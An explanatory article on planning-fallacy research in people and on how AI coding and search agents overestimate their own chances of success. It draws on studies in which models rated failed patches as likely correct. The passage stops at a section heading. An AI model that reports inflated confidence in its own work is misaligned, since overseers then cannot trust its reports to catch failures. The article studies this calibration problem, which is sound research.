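# What planning-fallacy research suggests about correcting AI agents' optimism

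## What the planning fallacy is and how optimism is measured

The planning fallacy is the tendency to predict that one's own task will go better, usually faster, than similar past tasks did, despite knowing how those tasks went. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) gives the example of academics who take a stuffed briefcase home on Friday, fully intending to finish everything in it. Many of them expect to finish even though they know that on earlier weekends they never got beyond the first job or two.

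The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the term "planning fallacy" in a 1979 paper. In *Intuitive Prediction*, the 1977 report version of that paper, they pointed to scientists and writers who underestimate how long a project will take despite ample experience of missing their own schedules. They thought wishful thinking explained some of this, but said the error often appears even when people are penalized for underestimating.

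Kahneman and the management researcher Dan Lovallo broadened the term "planning fallacy" in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2003. Under their definition, as *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) reports it, people underestimate the costs, completion times and risks of a planned action and overestimate its benefits. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, calls this broader idea the planning fallacy "writ large" to distinguish it from the original idea about time. The original was not entirely about time, however, since the 1977 report briefly mentions underestimated cost.

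The subject now extends to AI agents, language models that carry out tasks over many steps. People who hand work to an agent want to know beforehand whether it will succeed, how long it will take and what it will cost, and they can ask the agent to predict this. How far they should trust the answer depends partly on how optimistic it is, and psychologists have studied optimistic forecasts in people for decades.

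Kahneman and Tversky traced the human error to the information that forecasters use. A forecaster who takes the inside view studies the case at hand, such as the steps of the plan, the known obstacles and the materials on order. A forecaster who takes the outside view looks at how similar cases turned out. (Kahneman and Tversky's 1977 report uses the terms "internal" and "external approach"; *Timid choices and bold forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) uses "inside view".) The set of similar past cases is the reference class, and the frequency of an outcome within it is the base rate. If a builder finished three of the last twelve kitchens on time, the base rate of on-time kitchens is one in four, however good the drawings for the next one look.

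The inside view can produce low estimates even when each judgment in it is sensible. A late delivery, a strike or bad weather is enough to delay a building's opening. Suppose five such disturbances are possible, each independent and 10 percent likely. The chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent, yet a planner who considers them one at a time will be tempted to dismiss every one. The outside view doesn't require a list of disturbances because, as Flyvbjerg points out, the results of finished projects already include whatever went wrong, foreseen or not. Kahneman and Tversky based a corrective procedure on the same idea.

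### Errors that resemble the planning fallacy

The planning fallacy is narrower than general optimism. A generally optimistic person may think well of past projects, the next one, and other people's. Buehler and colleagues describe the planning fallacy as a fairly pessimistic theory of how projects go in general, combined with an optimistic judgment about a specific project. Students in their classroom survey reported finishing about two thirds of their previous projects later than expected, so they knew their own record. Flyvbjerg reasonably treats the planning fallacy as a form of optimism bias, but plenty of optimism doesn't involve neglecting a past record.

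Forecasts can also be too precise. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separate three things that researchers have called overconfidence: overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself relative to others, and being too precise in one's beliefs. The third, overprecision, shows up in ranges that are too narrow. Kahneman and Tversky reported that when people state a range that should contain the true value 98 percent of the time, the value typically falls outside it on more than 25 percent of questions. It can fall on either side of the range. A planner who always promises a report in nine to eleven days, but takes six days one month and fourteen the next, is overprecise without being biased towards optimism.

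Some low estimates are not predictions. Replying to Lovallo and Kahneman, Flyvbjerg (2003), in *Delusions of Success*, objected that when forecasters adjust their numbers under organisational pressure, "deliberate deception is a more accurate term" than optimism. The Sydney Opera House, a common example of bad planning, involved both. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, describe its first budget of 7 million Australian dollars as a political figure, low enough to win approval before an election. The building cost 102 million. The architect's son, who is not a neutral source, put the real budget at eight times the published one, or about 56 million. If he is right, the 7 million was never an honest forecast, and only the overrun from 56 to 102 million, some 80 percent, could be due to the planning fallacy.

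Forecasts can also miss through ordinary error. Flyvbjerg and colleagues allow for bad luck as well as honest mistakes and deception, and a single late project could be due to any of these, so a series of forecasts is more informative. Buehler and colleagues asked 37 psychology students, late in the academic year, when they would submit their theses. The 33 who had finished by the time the records closed had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Their average error was 22.6 days ignoring direction, and 21.6 days when early finishes were allowed to offset late ones. Random errors would have cancelled almost completely, but these barely did because the late finishes far outweighed the early ones.

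*Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) reserves the term "planning fallacy" for people who underestimate although they realise that similar tasks have taken longer, so even a systematic underestimate may not qualify. For example, a carpenter building a boat for the first time, who knows of nobody who has built one, might allow four months and take seven. That underestimate falls outside the strict definition because the carpenter knew of no earlier projects to learn from. Fewer projects are exempt than it may seem, since planners often believe that their project has no precedents when it has many. Flyvbjerg's example is California's high-speed railway, which is the first in the state, though builders elsewhere have completed dozens. A planner who knows the results of those projects and ignores them may be committing the planning fallacy, while one who has never heard of them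 has done poor research.

The definition of the planning fallacy compares a forecast with past results, so an early finish does not rule the fallacy out. Suppose a translator's last ten manuals took about ten days each. If the translator promises the next one in twelve days and delivers it in nine, the forecast was too cautious. It was also less optimistic than the record, so this is not the planning fallacy. If the translator instead promises the manual in six days and delivers it in five, the promise was still far more optimistic than the record. The translator may have had a good reason, such as new software, or may have been lucky. One outcome cannot show whether the translator was right to depart from the record, though the outcomes of twenty such promises could.

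### What researchers ask an AI agent to predict

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser. A run is one complete attempt at a task. The agent's success estimate is its stated probability that it will complete, or has completed, the task correctly.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the probability of success before, during and after runs on 100 programming tasks. Before a run, the model received the task description and could read the existing code and its version history, but it could not change or execute anything. The researchers blocked execution so that the model would reason about the difficulty of the task and not about its own half-finished solution. During a run, they showed the model everything the agent had done so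 far at 25, 50 and 75 percent of the steps, and asked for a new estimate each time. After the run, the model inspected the code with the proposed change in place and estimated the probability that the change was correct. In one variant, it first had to look for bugs.

In their notation, the quantity at each point is

P(agent_M succeeds on t | I)

where t is the task, M is the underlying model and I is the information available at that moment. Only I changes between the three points, so a difference between an early and a late estimate reflects what the model has seen and not how capable it is.

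These estimates differ from the human definition in two ways. First, a separate instance of the model makes the estimate, so the agent is predicting its "own" work only in the sense that the two models are identical. This distinction matters for people, since Buehler and colleagues found that they underestimate their own completion times but not other people's. Second, the estimating model isn't given the results of earlier runs, though it may have learned something in training about how similar systems performed. Kaddour and colleagues found many inflated estimates under these conditions, which is evidence of overconfidence. To show a planning fallacy in the strict sense, an experimenter would have to give the model the earlier results and find that it still predicted something better.

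Besides its chance of success, an agent can misjudge how long a run will take and how many resources it will use, which researchers often count in tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Suppose an agent estimates a 90 percent chance of success and expects to need 40 minutes and 50,000 tokens, but the run fails after 10 minutes and 200,000 tokens. The agent was too optimistic about success and token use but too pessimistic about duration, which a single optimism score would hide.

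Wiese and colleagues distinguish the time a person spends working on a task from the time at which the task is finished, which also depends on interruptions, competing activities and procrastination. People seem more prone to optimism when they predict the finishing time. The gap between the two is much smaller for an agent that works without a break. The thesis study measured finishing times, while Kaddour and colleagues measured success, so their results differ in the quantity measured as well as in who made the forecasts.

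### Measures of forecast quality

For durations and costs, the average signed error shows whether forecasts run too low or too high, and the correlation between forecasts and results shows whether the forecasts put tasks in the right order. Forecasts can do badly on one measure and well on the other. The thesis students were about three weeks too optimistic, but their forecasts correlated strongly with the actual times (r = 0.77), meaning that students who predicted a later date generally finished later.

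Success estimates need different measures because the forecast is a probability and the result is either yes or no. These measures still distinguish level from order. Calibration, which concerns level, is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the tasks it rates at 0.8 will succeed. Discrimination, which concerns order, is the ability to give higher estimates to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail. Ten invented tasks are enough to illustrate the standard scores.

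| Task | Success estimate | Result | Estimate lowered by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | success | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | success | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | failure | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | success | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.9 | failure | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.7 | failure | 0.3 |
| 7 | 0.7 | failure | 0.3 |
| 8 | 0.7 | success | 0.3 |
| 9 | 0.7 | failure | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.7 | failure | 0.3 |

**Overconfidence** is the average success estimate minus the actual success rate. Here the average estimate is 0.8 and four of ten tasks succeed, so overconfidence is 0.4. Psychologists use the same subtraction for people, and *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* applies it to medical judgments under the name "bias index". It measures what Moore and Healy call overestimation, but not whether the ranges people give are too narrow.

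**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency across groups of similar estimates, weighted by group size. The tasks rated 0.9 succeed 60 percent of the time, a gap of 0.3, and those rated 0.7 succeed 20 percent of the time, a gap of 0.5. Both groups hold five tasks, so the ECE is 0.4. This equals the overconfidence figure because both groups err in the same direction. If one group's estimates had been too high and the other's too low, the errors would have partly cancelled in the overconfidence figure but not in the ECE.

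**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, with success coded as 1 and failure as 0:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − y)²

A lower score is better. A task given a 0.9 chance of success adds 0.81 to the sum if it fails and 0.01 if it succeeds. The score for the ten tasks is 0.37.

**AUROC** measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, four successes and six failures make 24 pairs. If the success has the higher estimate in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the failure has the higher estimate in 2, the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

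The right-hand column shows the same estimates with 0.4 subtracted from each. Overconfidence falls to zero, the ECE falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and the Brier score falls from 0.37 to 0.21. The AUROC stays at 0.71 because subtracting the same amount from every estimate doesn't change their order, unless some reach zero and can go no lower. The agent looks far better calibrated, but its ability to tell tasks it will complete from tasks it will fail is unchanged.

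How much that matters depends on the use. Someone budgeting for all ten tasks gains a lot, since the estimates now add up to four successes, the true number, instead of eight. Someone who has time to check only five results gains nothing, because the five lowest estimates belong to the same tasks as before and include the same four failures. A fixed rule such as "accept anything rated 0.6 or higher" goes from accepting all ten results to accepting none, which is safer but not much more useful.

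An agent that stated 0.4 for every task would have an ECE of zero but no discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.24. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so the lowered estimates score slightly better, at 0.21. The ECE also depends on how the estimates are grouped, which is a weakness in small samples. Putting all ten lowered estimates into one group reduces their ECE from 0.1 to 0.

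Subtracting a constant is a crude form of recalibration, which means adjusting stated probabilities by a formula fitted to past estimates and outcomes. A common version, Platt scaling, adjusts every estimate using a fitted S-shaped curve. For the ten tasks, replacing 0.9 with 0.6 and 0.7 with 0.2 would bring the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.20. This overstates how well the method works, because the replacements come from the same tasks used to test them. A fair test needs new tasks. The AUROC again stays the same as long as the formula keeps the estimates in the same order.

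So a remedy may lower an agent's expected calibration error without making the agent any better at predicting which tasks will fail. To test for this, Kaddour and colleagues compare how much a new prompt lowers the agent's estimates on failed and successful tasks. If the drops are equal, recalibrating the original estimates could have achieved the same result without the extra prompting. If the drop is larger on failed tasks, the new prompt has elicited information that the old estimates lacked.

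## How far human estimates fall short, and when they do not

The best-known figures on the planning fallacy come from a study by Buehler and colleagues, in which students expected to finish their theses in 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. To make the test strict, the researchers chose a project that mattered to the students, asked for forecasts when it was close to completion, and got the finishing dates from the course coordinator, not the students' memories. Only 30 percent of the students submitted by the date they had given as their most accurate prediction.

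Each student also predicted when they would finish if everything went as well as it possibly could, and when they would finish if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The worst-case forecasts averaged 48.6 days, still a week short of the actual time, though in a group this small a gap of a week could be chance. But only 49 percent of the students finished by their own worst-case date. The worst-case forecasts were less optimistic than the ordinary ones but no more accurate. Their average error, ignoring direction, was 23.2 days, compared with 22.6 for the ordinary forecasts, because some students were now far too pessimistic while others were still far too optimistic.

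Buehler and colleagues then studied smaller jobs. In their second study, students described a school project and a nonacademic task, such as fixing a bicycle or cleaning an apartment, that they intended to finish within a week. Almost half of these projects and tasks were unfinished when the week ended. In the third study, students predicted when they would finish a school project planned for the next two weeks. In both studies, the researchers also asked how sure the students were of meeting their dates, and relied on the students' own reports of when they finished.

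| Forecast | Predicted days | Actual days | Average certainty | Finished by predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis, best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | not asked | 30% |
| Thesis, if all went well | 27.4 | 55.5 | not asked | 11% |
| Thesis, if all went badly | 48.6 | 55.5 | not asked | 49% |
| School project, second study | 5.8 | 10.7 | 74% | 37% |
| Other task, second study | 5.0 | 9.2 | 70% | 43% |
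| School project, third study | 6.0 | 7.1 | 84% | 44% |

The averages in days leave out anyone who had not finished when the researchers stopped tracking, including four thesis students, so the true delays were somewhat longer. The percentages count those people as late.

The delay in the third study was only about a day, and deadlines may explain why. Students in that study had to state the project's deadline before forecasting, and their forecasts followed the deadlines closely (r = 0.87). In the second study, students reported the deadline a week after forecasting. Their forecasts were only weakly correlated with the deadlines (r = 0.23), although their finishing times were strongly correlated with them (r = 0.82). The students with deadlines in that study predicted 5.9 days for projects due in 12.9 and took 11.0.

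Wiese and colleagues cite later research that found underestimates for many kinds of personal, academic and work tasks. Direct replications are scarcer, and the thesis study does not appear to have had a registered one, in which researchers commit to their methods and analysis in advance. At least one attempt to replicate a related experiment failed, but that experiment tested a remedy for optimistic predictions. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, could not reproduce an earlier finding that students made more realistic predictions after listing reasons they might do poorly in an exam.

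### Software and large public projects

Professionals also tend to underestimate large jobs. *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, by Moløkken and Jørgensen, compares ten surveys first published between 1984 and 2002. It concludes that 60 to 80 percent of software projects exceed their budget or schedule, and that the average overrun in cost or effort is probably 30 to 40 percent. In the oldest survey, which covered 72 projects at large American organisations, 61 percent went over budget and 10 percent came in under it.

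Later figures are similar. *A Survey on Software Estimation in the Norwegian Industry* (Molokken-Ostvold, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2004) reports an average effort overrun of 41 percent, based on interviews with the managers of 52 projects. *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* (Jørgensen, 2014) puts the average at about 30 percent and reports little change since the 1980s.

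A much higher and better-known figure comes from the Standish Group, a consultancy that reported an average cost overrun of 89 percent in 1994. Moløkken and Jørgensen doubt this figure, partly because the company refused to explain how it had chosen its projects, calling the details business secrets. Its questionnaire also seems to have offered no answer for projects that came in under budget except "less than 20% overrun", which would push the average up. In *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns*, Jørgensen and Moløkken give the Standish figure as 189 percent and note that government reports have relied on it. The two figures would agree if 189 percent were the final cost as a share of the estimate rather than the overrun.

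None of the other surveys used a random sample, and in three of them fewer than a quarter of those approached replied. Managers reporting on their own projects may also have played down the overruns. The true average overrun could therefore be higher or lower than 30 to 40 percent.

Large public projects can exceed their forecasts by much more. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) quotes Flyvbjerg's finding that the Summer Olympics cost on average 252 percent more than forecast and the Winter Olympics 135 percent more. No Games in the record cost less than forecast. The book also describes a study of infrastructure projects by Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who judged that in 78 percent of cases the planners had underestimated the difficulties without enough benefits to make up for it. These errors concern costs and benefits, so they fall under the broader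 definition of the planning fallacy. Some of the forecasts may also have been deliberately low.

### Short tasks and long ones

Underestimation is far from universal. For a 2012 review, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen searched systematically for studies that compared predicted with actual working time. The typical error was 20 to 30 percent, but they found no general tendency towards optimism or pessimism across the tasks and projects.

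Estimates for small software tasks were about right on average or even too high, but projects of at least 100 working hours had a median overrun of about 20 percent. Experiments also suggest that people overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones. Long projects have more steps to forget and more chances of serious trouble, while laboratory tasks are usually short and hold few surprises. The consequences of being late also affect estimates. People tend to allow too much time when a low estimate would leave angry customers waiting for their food.

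This review does not contradict the student studies, because it mostly covers working time, whereas the students predicted when they would finish. A student may know that an essay takes six hours to write and still be wrong about which week they will write it.

### Overruns without optimism

Some overruns would occur even if nobody were optimistic. The time a job takes cannot be less than zero but has hardly any upper limit, so the distribution of actual times is usually right-skewed, with a long tail of late finishes. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen illustrate this with an imaginary commuter whose drive to work most often takes 30 minutes. Because of occasional heavy traffic, the median drive is 37 minutes and the mean is 40.

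If the commuter forecasts the most likely time, 30 minutes, every day, about 70 percent of the drives will take longer. Over 200 drives, the forecasts will total 6,000 minutes and the driving about 8,000, an overrun of a third. If the commuter forecasts the median instead, only half the drives will take longer than forecast, but the total will still be about 600 minutes too low, at 7,400, because only forecasts of the mean add up to the right total.

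The same thing happens in real projects. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe an IT project in which the forecasts were too high for 215 tasks and too low for 196. The project still ran 15 percent over, taking 3,130 hours instead of 2,723, because the worst overruns were much larger than the best savings. A task forecast at 30 hours can save at most 30 hours, but it runs over by 270 if it takes ten times as long. In a set of 4,000 software projects, the median overrun was around zero, but the mean was 107 percent.

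An average overrun is therefore weak evidence of optimism, and skewness alone could produce the 30 to 40 percent averages in the software surveys. Only half of projects should run over if the forecasts are correct medians, but the 60 to 80 percent that did is about what one would expect from forecasters who, like the commuter, name the most likely result. Many software developers seem to do this or something more optimistic. When asked what they had meant by an estimate they had just given, 37 percent chose the effort required if no unexpected problems arose, 27 percent the most likely effort and 5 percent the median, while 22 percent did not know. The developers may not have misjudged anything, although a client who has to pay for all the hours is still short of money.

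This objection does not explain the student results, because the students also said how sure they were. Someone who knowingly forecasts the most likely date for a skewed task should expect to miss it more often than not. The students in the second study were 74 percent sure of meeting their dates for school projects, and they met 37 percent of them. In a more direct test, which the same three psychologists reported in 1995, students named the dates by which they thought they had a 50, 75 or 99 percent chance of finishing an academic project. Only 13 percent finished by their 50 percent date, and 45 percent by their 99 percent date. Skewness cannot explain those results, or why half the thesis students missed a date that assumed everything would go badly. It also explains the Olympic cost overruns poorly, since even a forecaster who always named the most likely cost would sometimes be too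 high.

### Overruns caused by selection

Forecasts can also look optimistic because low forecasts are the ones that lead to projects. Suppose five contractors bid for a job that would cost any of them €100,000. Their estimates are right on average but follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of €20,000. The lowest of the five will average about €77,000. If the contractors bid what they expect to spend and the client takes the cheapest bid, the winner will typically overrun by about 30 percent, even though the contractors as a group are unbiased. With two bidders, the overrun would be about 13 percent. Economists call this the winner's curse.

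Selection can occur without bidding. In an example from Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, a couple who expect repainting the kitchen cabinets to be a lot of work may decide to keep the old colour. A couple who expect it to be quick will start painting, and only jobs that people start can run over.

This weakens the software evidence further, because many of the projects presumably had to win a contract or internal approval. It also affects the infrastructure figures, because governments are more likely to approve a project if its costs look low and its benefits high. Approved projects would therefore tend to turn out worse than forecast even if planners erred equally in both directions. The Olympic overruns are too large for selection alone to explain. Honest estimates would routinely have to be wrong by a factor of about three for the final cost to exceed the lowest of five by 252 percent.

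Some of the student results are also vulnerable to selection bias. Buehler and colleagues asked for projects that students intended to finish within a week or two, and students are likely to pick projects that seem shorter than they are. The thesis study avoids this problem because all the students made their forecasts in the last semester of the thesis course, too late for a low forecast to influence which project they took on.

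### Does size cause the overrun?

The link between project size and overruns can also be an artifact of measuring size by the hours a project took. Suppose a team forecasts 100 hours for each of 90 projects, and 30 of them take 60 hours, 30 take 100 and 30 take 140. The forecasts are right on average, but an analyst who sorts the projects by actual hours will count the ones that went badly as "large" and conclude that the team overestimates small projects by 40 hours and underestimates large ones by 40.

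Sorting projects by forecast size removes that distortion but can introduce the opposite one. If every project takes 100 hours and the forecasts vary at random between 60 and 140, the projects with large forecasts will look overestimated. A finding that projects with larger forecasts overrun by more would therefore be fairly convincing, because this distortion would push the result the other way.

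In a survey of Dutch organisations that Moløkken and Jørgensen reviewed, Heemstra and Kusters found overruns of more than 10 percent in 55 percent of very large projects, compared with 28 percent of all projects. But they defined a very large project as one that had consumed more than 200 person-months, so the extra work on a troubled project could by itself have moved it into that group. The American survey of 72 projects found overruns equally common among small, medium and large projects.

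Experiments are less open to this objection when the researcher sets the short and long tasks, because a slow participant cannot turn a short task into a long one. So the experimental finding that people tend to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones is more credible than the survey figures on project size. The objection does not apply to the thesis study, which averaged over all the students who finished, regardless of how long they took.

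### Developers' estimates of the effect of AI tools

A recent trial of AI tools provides an example of misjudged working time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which was run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. The tasks took two hours on average, and the developers forecast how long each would take with and without AI tools. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use the tools. Because the assignment was random, neither the skewness of task times nor the choice of tasks can easily explain a difference between the two conditions.

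The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24 percent, but it lengthened them by 19 percent, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. A developer would have expected a task that took 100 minutes without AI to take 76 minutes with it, but it would have taken 119. After the study, the developers still believed that AI had shortened their tasks by 20 percent. Outside experts were further off, even though the researchers offered to pay them for accuracy. Economists predicted a reduction of 39 percent, and machine learning specialists predicted 38 percent.

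The developers misjudged the effect of the AI tools, but they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. Becker and colleagues found that forecast and actual times correlated at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it.

The developers thought their experience supported their optimism, so this was not the planning fallacy in the strict sense. Measured times could have corrected the forecast, but consulting their memories would not have.

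The slowdown is now out of date. The developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which counted as state of the art in early 2025. METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and used newer tools. AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18 percent for ten developers from the first trial and by 4 percent for 47 new ones, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. Developers who expect AI to save them time are therefore more likely to be right now than in early 2025.

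It is harder to tell whether they still overestimate the saving. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Respondents also recalled a 1.3-fold increase in value for March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey covered a much wider group and asked about value instead of time, so both results could be right. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the earlier error, or they may have overcorrected for it.

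## How AI agents misjudge whether they will succeed

AI agents can overestimate their chance of success by about as much as students overestimate their chance of finishing on time. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, review finished work by another instance of itself. On average, it estimated a 73 percent chance of success, but the true rate was 35 percent. That 38-point gap is almost the same as the one for school projects in Buehler and colleagues' second study, though the close match is partly luck, since the students were forecasting dates and the model was judging code. Another model in Kaddour and colleagues' study was 55 points too high.

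### Estimates before, during and after a run

Kaddour and colleagues drew their 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of problems from real software projects. The average solution changes 107 lines of code across about four files. Three models from late 2025 attempted the tasks: GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how often the models succeeded and the average success estimate at each point.

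| Model | Success rate | Before the run | 25% through | 50% through | 75% through | After the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Before the run, Gemini 3 Pro predicted near-certain success on every task. Checking its estimates against another model's would have helped little, because the models tended to be wrong on the same tasks. All three models' estimates fell on the same side of 50 percent for 87 percent of the tasks, and only 13 percent of these shared predictions were right.

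Large overestimates were much more common than large underestimates. Across all models and methods, 62 percent of the estimates for failed runs were 0.7 or higher, while only 11 percent of the estimates for successful runs were below 0.3. A preference for their own patches (proposed code changes) cannot explain this, because the models were also overconfident about patches from other models.

The models' uncorrected estimates had worse Brier scores than a forecast that simply gave each model's overall success rate for every task. That forecast would have scored 0.23 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, where lower is better. The estimates the models made before the run scored 0.33, 0.77 and 0.34, and those they made afterwards scored 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36.

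The estimates were not much better at ranking tasks by likelihood of success. All three models did this slightly better before the run than when they reviewed the finished patch. AUROC fell from 0.62 (95 percent interval 0.50 to 0.75) to 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) to 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) for Claude, and from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini.

None of these differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues find the consistency across models suggestive, but three independent results would all point the same way by chance a quarter of the time, and these results are not independent because the models worked on the same tasks. It is safer to conclude that seeing the patch did not clearly help, which is still surprising.

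Their explanation is that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one task, adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the model estimated a 45 percent chance of success before the run and listed uncertainty about the exact name of an internal setting as the main risk. After reviewing a tidy patch, it raised its estimate to 82 percent, but the patch failed. This is only one case, but it shows how a reviewer can overlook a risk it had identified beforehand.

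During the run, Claude's average estimate fell from 58 percent to 17 percent, by which time it was 10 points too pessimistic. The average estimates for runs that would succeed and runs that would fail stayed within 5 points of each other throughout, so the drop was not a sign of growing realism. Claude's estimates fell slightly further on successful runs, by 46 points compared with 38. A supervisor who stopped runs when the estimate dropped would have stopped some that were going to succeed.

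Gemini was a partial exception, because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 between the first and last checks, though that figure is imprecise because there were only 22 successes. Claude's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52, and GPT-5.2-Codex's stayed close to 0.5.

Compared with using the review alone, taking the lower of the estimates from before and after the run reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude. Taking the higher estimate gave these two models their best AUROC scores, 0.68 and 0.65, but their worst calibration. Prompting the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence more than either combination.

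The problem also occurs outside programming. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five benchmarks tested, including online shopping tasks, with calibration errors from 0.24 to 0.66.

### Estimates by the agent doing the work

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, started with a simpler case. They showed models 1,140 short Python tasks and asked each model how likely it was to solve each task in a single attempt. The models attempted the tasks separately. The researchers turned off extended reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved a task before estimating its chance of success.

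Every model was overconfident, even with a warning in the prompt that wrongly predicting success would lead to "a very costly mistake". Most were still better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested five OpenAI and five Claude models on 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a related but easier benchmark than SWE-bench Pro. They counted GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning as two models. The newest models were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and estimated its chance of success after every call and after submitting.

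All ten models were overconfident. Only GPT-4o, the weakest, became substantially less overconfident as it worked, while every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

The Sonnet models' AUROC first rose and then fell below its starting value. The models quickly became confident on tasks they went on to solve, but their confidence then slowly rose on tasks they would fail too, making the two groups harder to tell apart. For four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, the estimate after submission distinguished solved from failed tasks significantly better than the one after the first tool call.

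*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) concludes that some failures of single-attempt patches on SWE-bench Verified may be hard for anyone to foresee. Failures in this setting also tend to leave no sign in the run.

### Why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other

Kaddour and colleagues found that agents' confidence fell during a run, while Barkan and colleagues found that it rose for the Claude Sonnet models. The choice of models probably doesn't fully explain this difference, because confidence moved in opposite directions even for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which the same company released within months of each other.

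The tasks differed more. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) reports that the typical patch in SWE-bench Verified is 14 lines long. The average in Kaddour and colleagues' sample was 107 lines. On a long task, an observer may see more false starts and more work left to do.

The prompts differed too. Barkan and colleagues prompted the working agent itself and offered some reassurance by telling it that 70 tool calls were more than the task strictly required. Kaddour and colleagues gave the record of the run to a separate instance and encouraged it to look for problems, asking whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion.

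The timing of the checks may matter most. Kaddour and colleagues made their last check during each run with a quarter of the run left. Barkan and colleagues timed their checks by tool calls, and if an agent submitted after 30 calls, they carried its last estimate forward to call 70. Their later averages therefore include more and more finished runs, while Kaddour and colleagues' checks during the run include none.

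The estimates made after the run fit this explanation. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate was 17 percent at the three-quarter mark but 61 percent for the finished patch. The models may have given low estimates to work that looked unfinished and high estimates to work that looked complete, whether or not it was correct. If so, the two studies disagree less than they seem to. Researchers would need to try both prompts at the same points in the same runs to be sure.

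In a third study, confidence moved in different directions depending on whether the agent's answer was correct. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, answer difficult questions, mostly by searching the web, and state their confidence at every step. The agents' final confidence was 15 points higher than their average over the first 70 percent of the run when the answer was correct, and 6 points lower when it was wrong.

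The final estimates distinguished successful runs from failed ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85, but halfway through the run no signal the researchers tested exceeded 0.60. Li and colleagues attribute the weaker midway results to agents changing direction. On one set of questions, agents did this at least once in 87 percent of runs, so an early estimate often concerned a line of search that the agent later dropped.

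The final estimates were probably better than in the coding studies because a search can produce evidence that shows whether an answer is correct. For example, an agent looking for a headmaster who taught a Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador can check a candidate's biography against each clue. A coding agent cannot see the hidden tests used to judge whether its patch is correct.

Even a respectable AUROC for predictions made during a run doesn't necessarily show that an agent can tell how its current attempt is going. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that a score pooled over many tasks and steps mixes foresight with differences in task difficulty and in how far the run has progressed. An agent could score well just by recognising hard tasks.

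### What overconfidence costs

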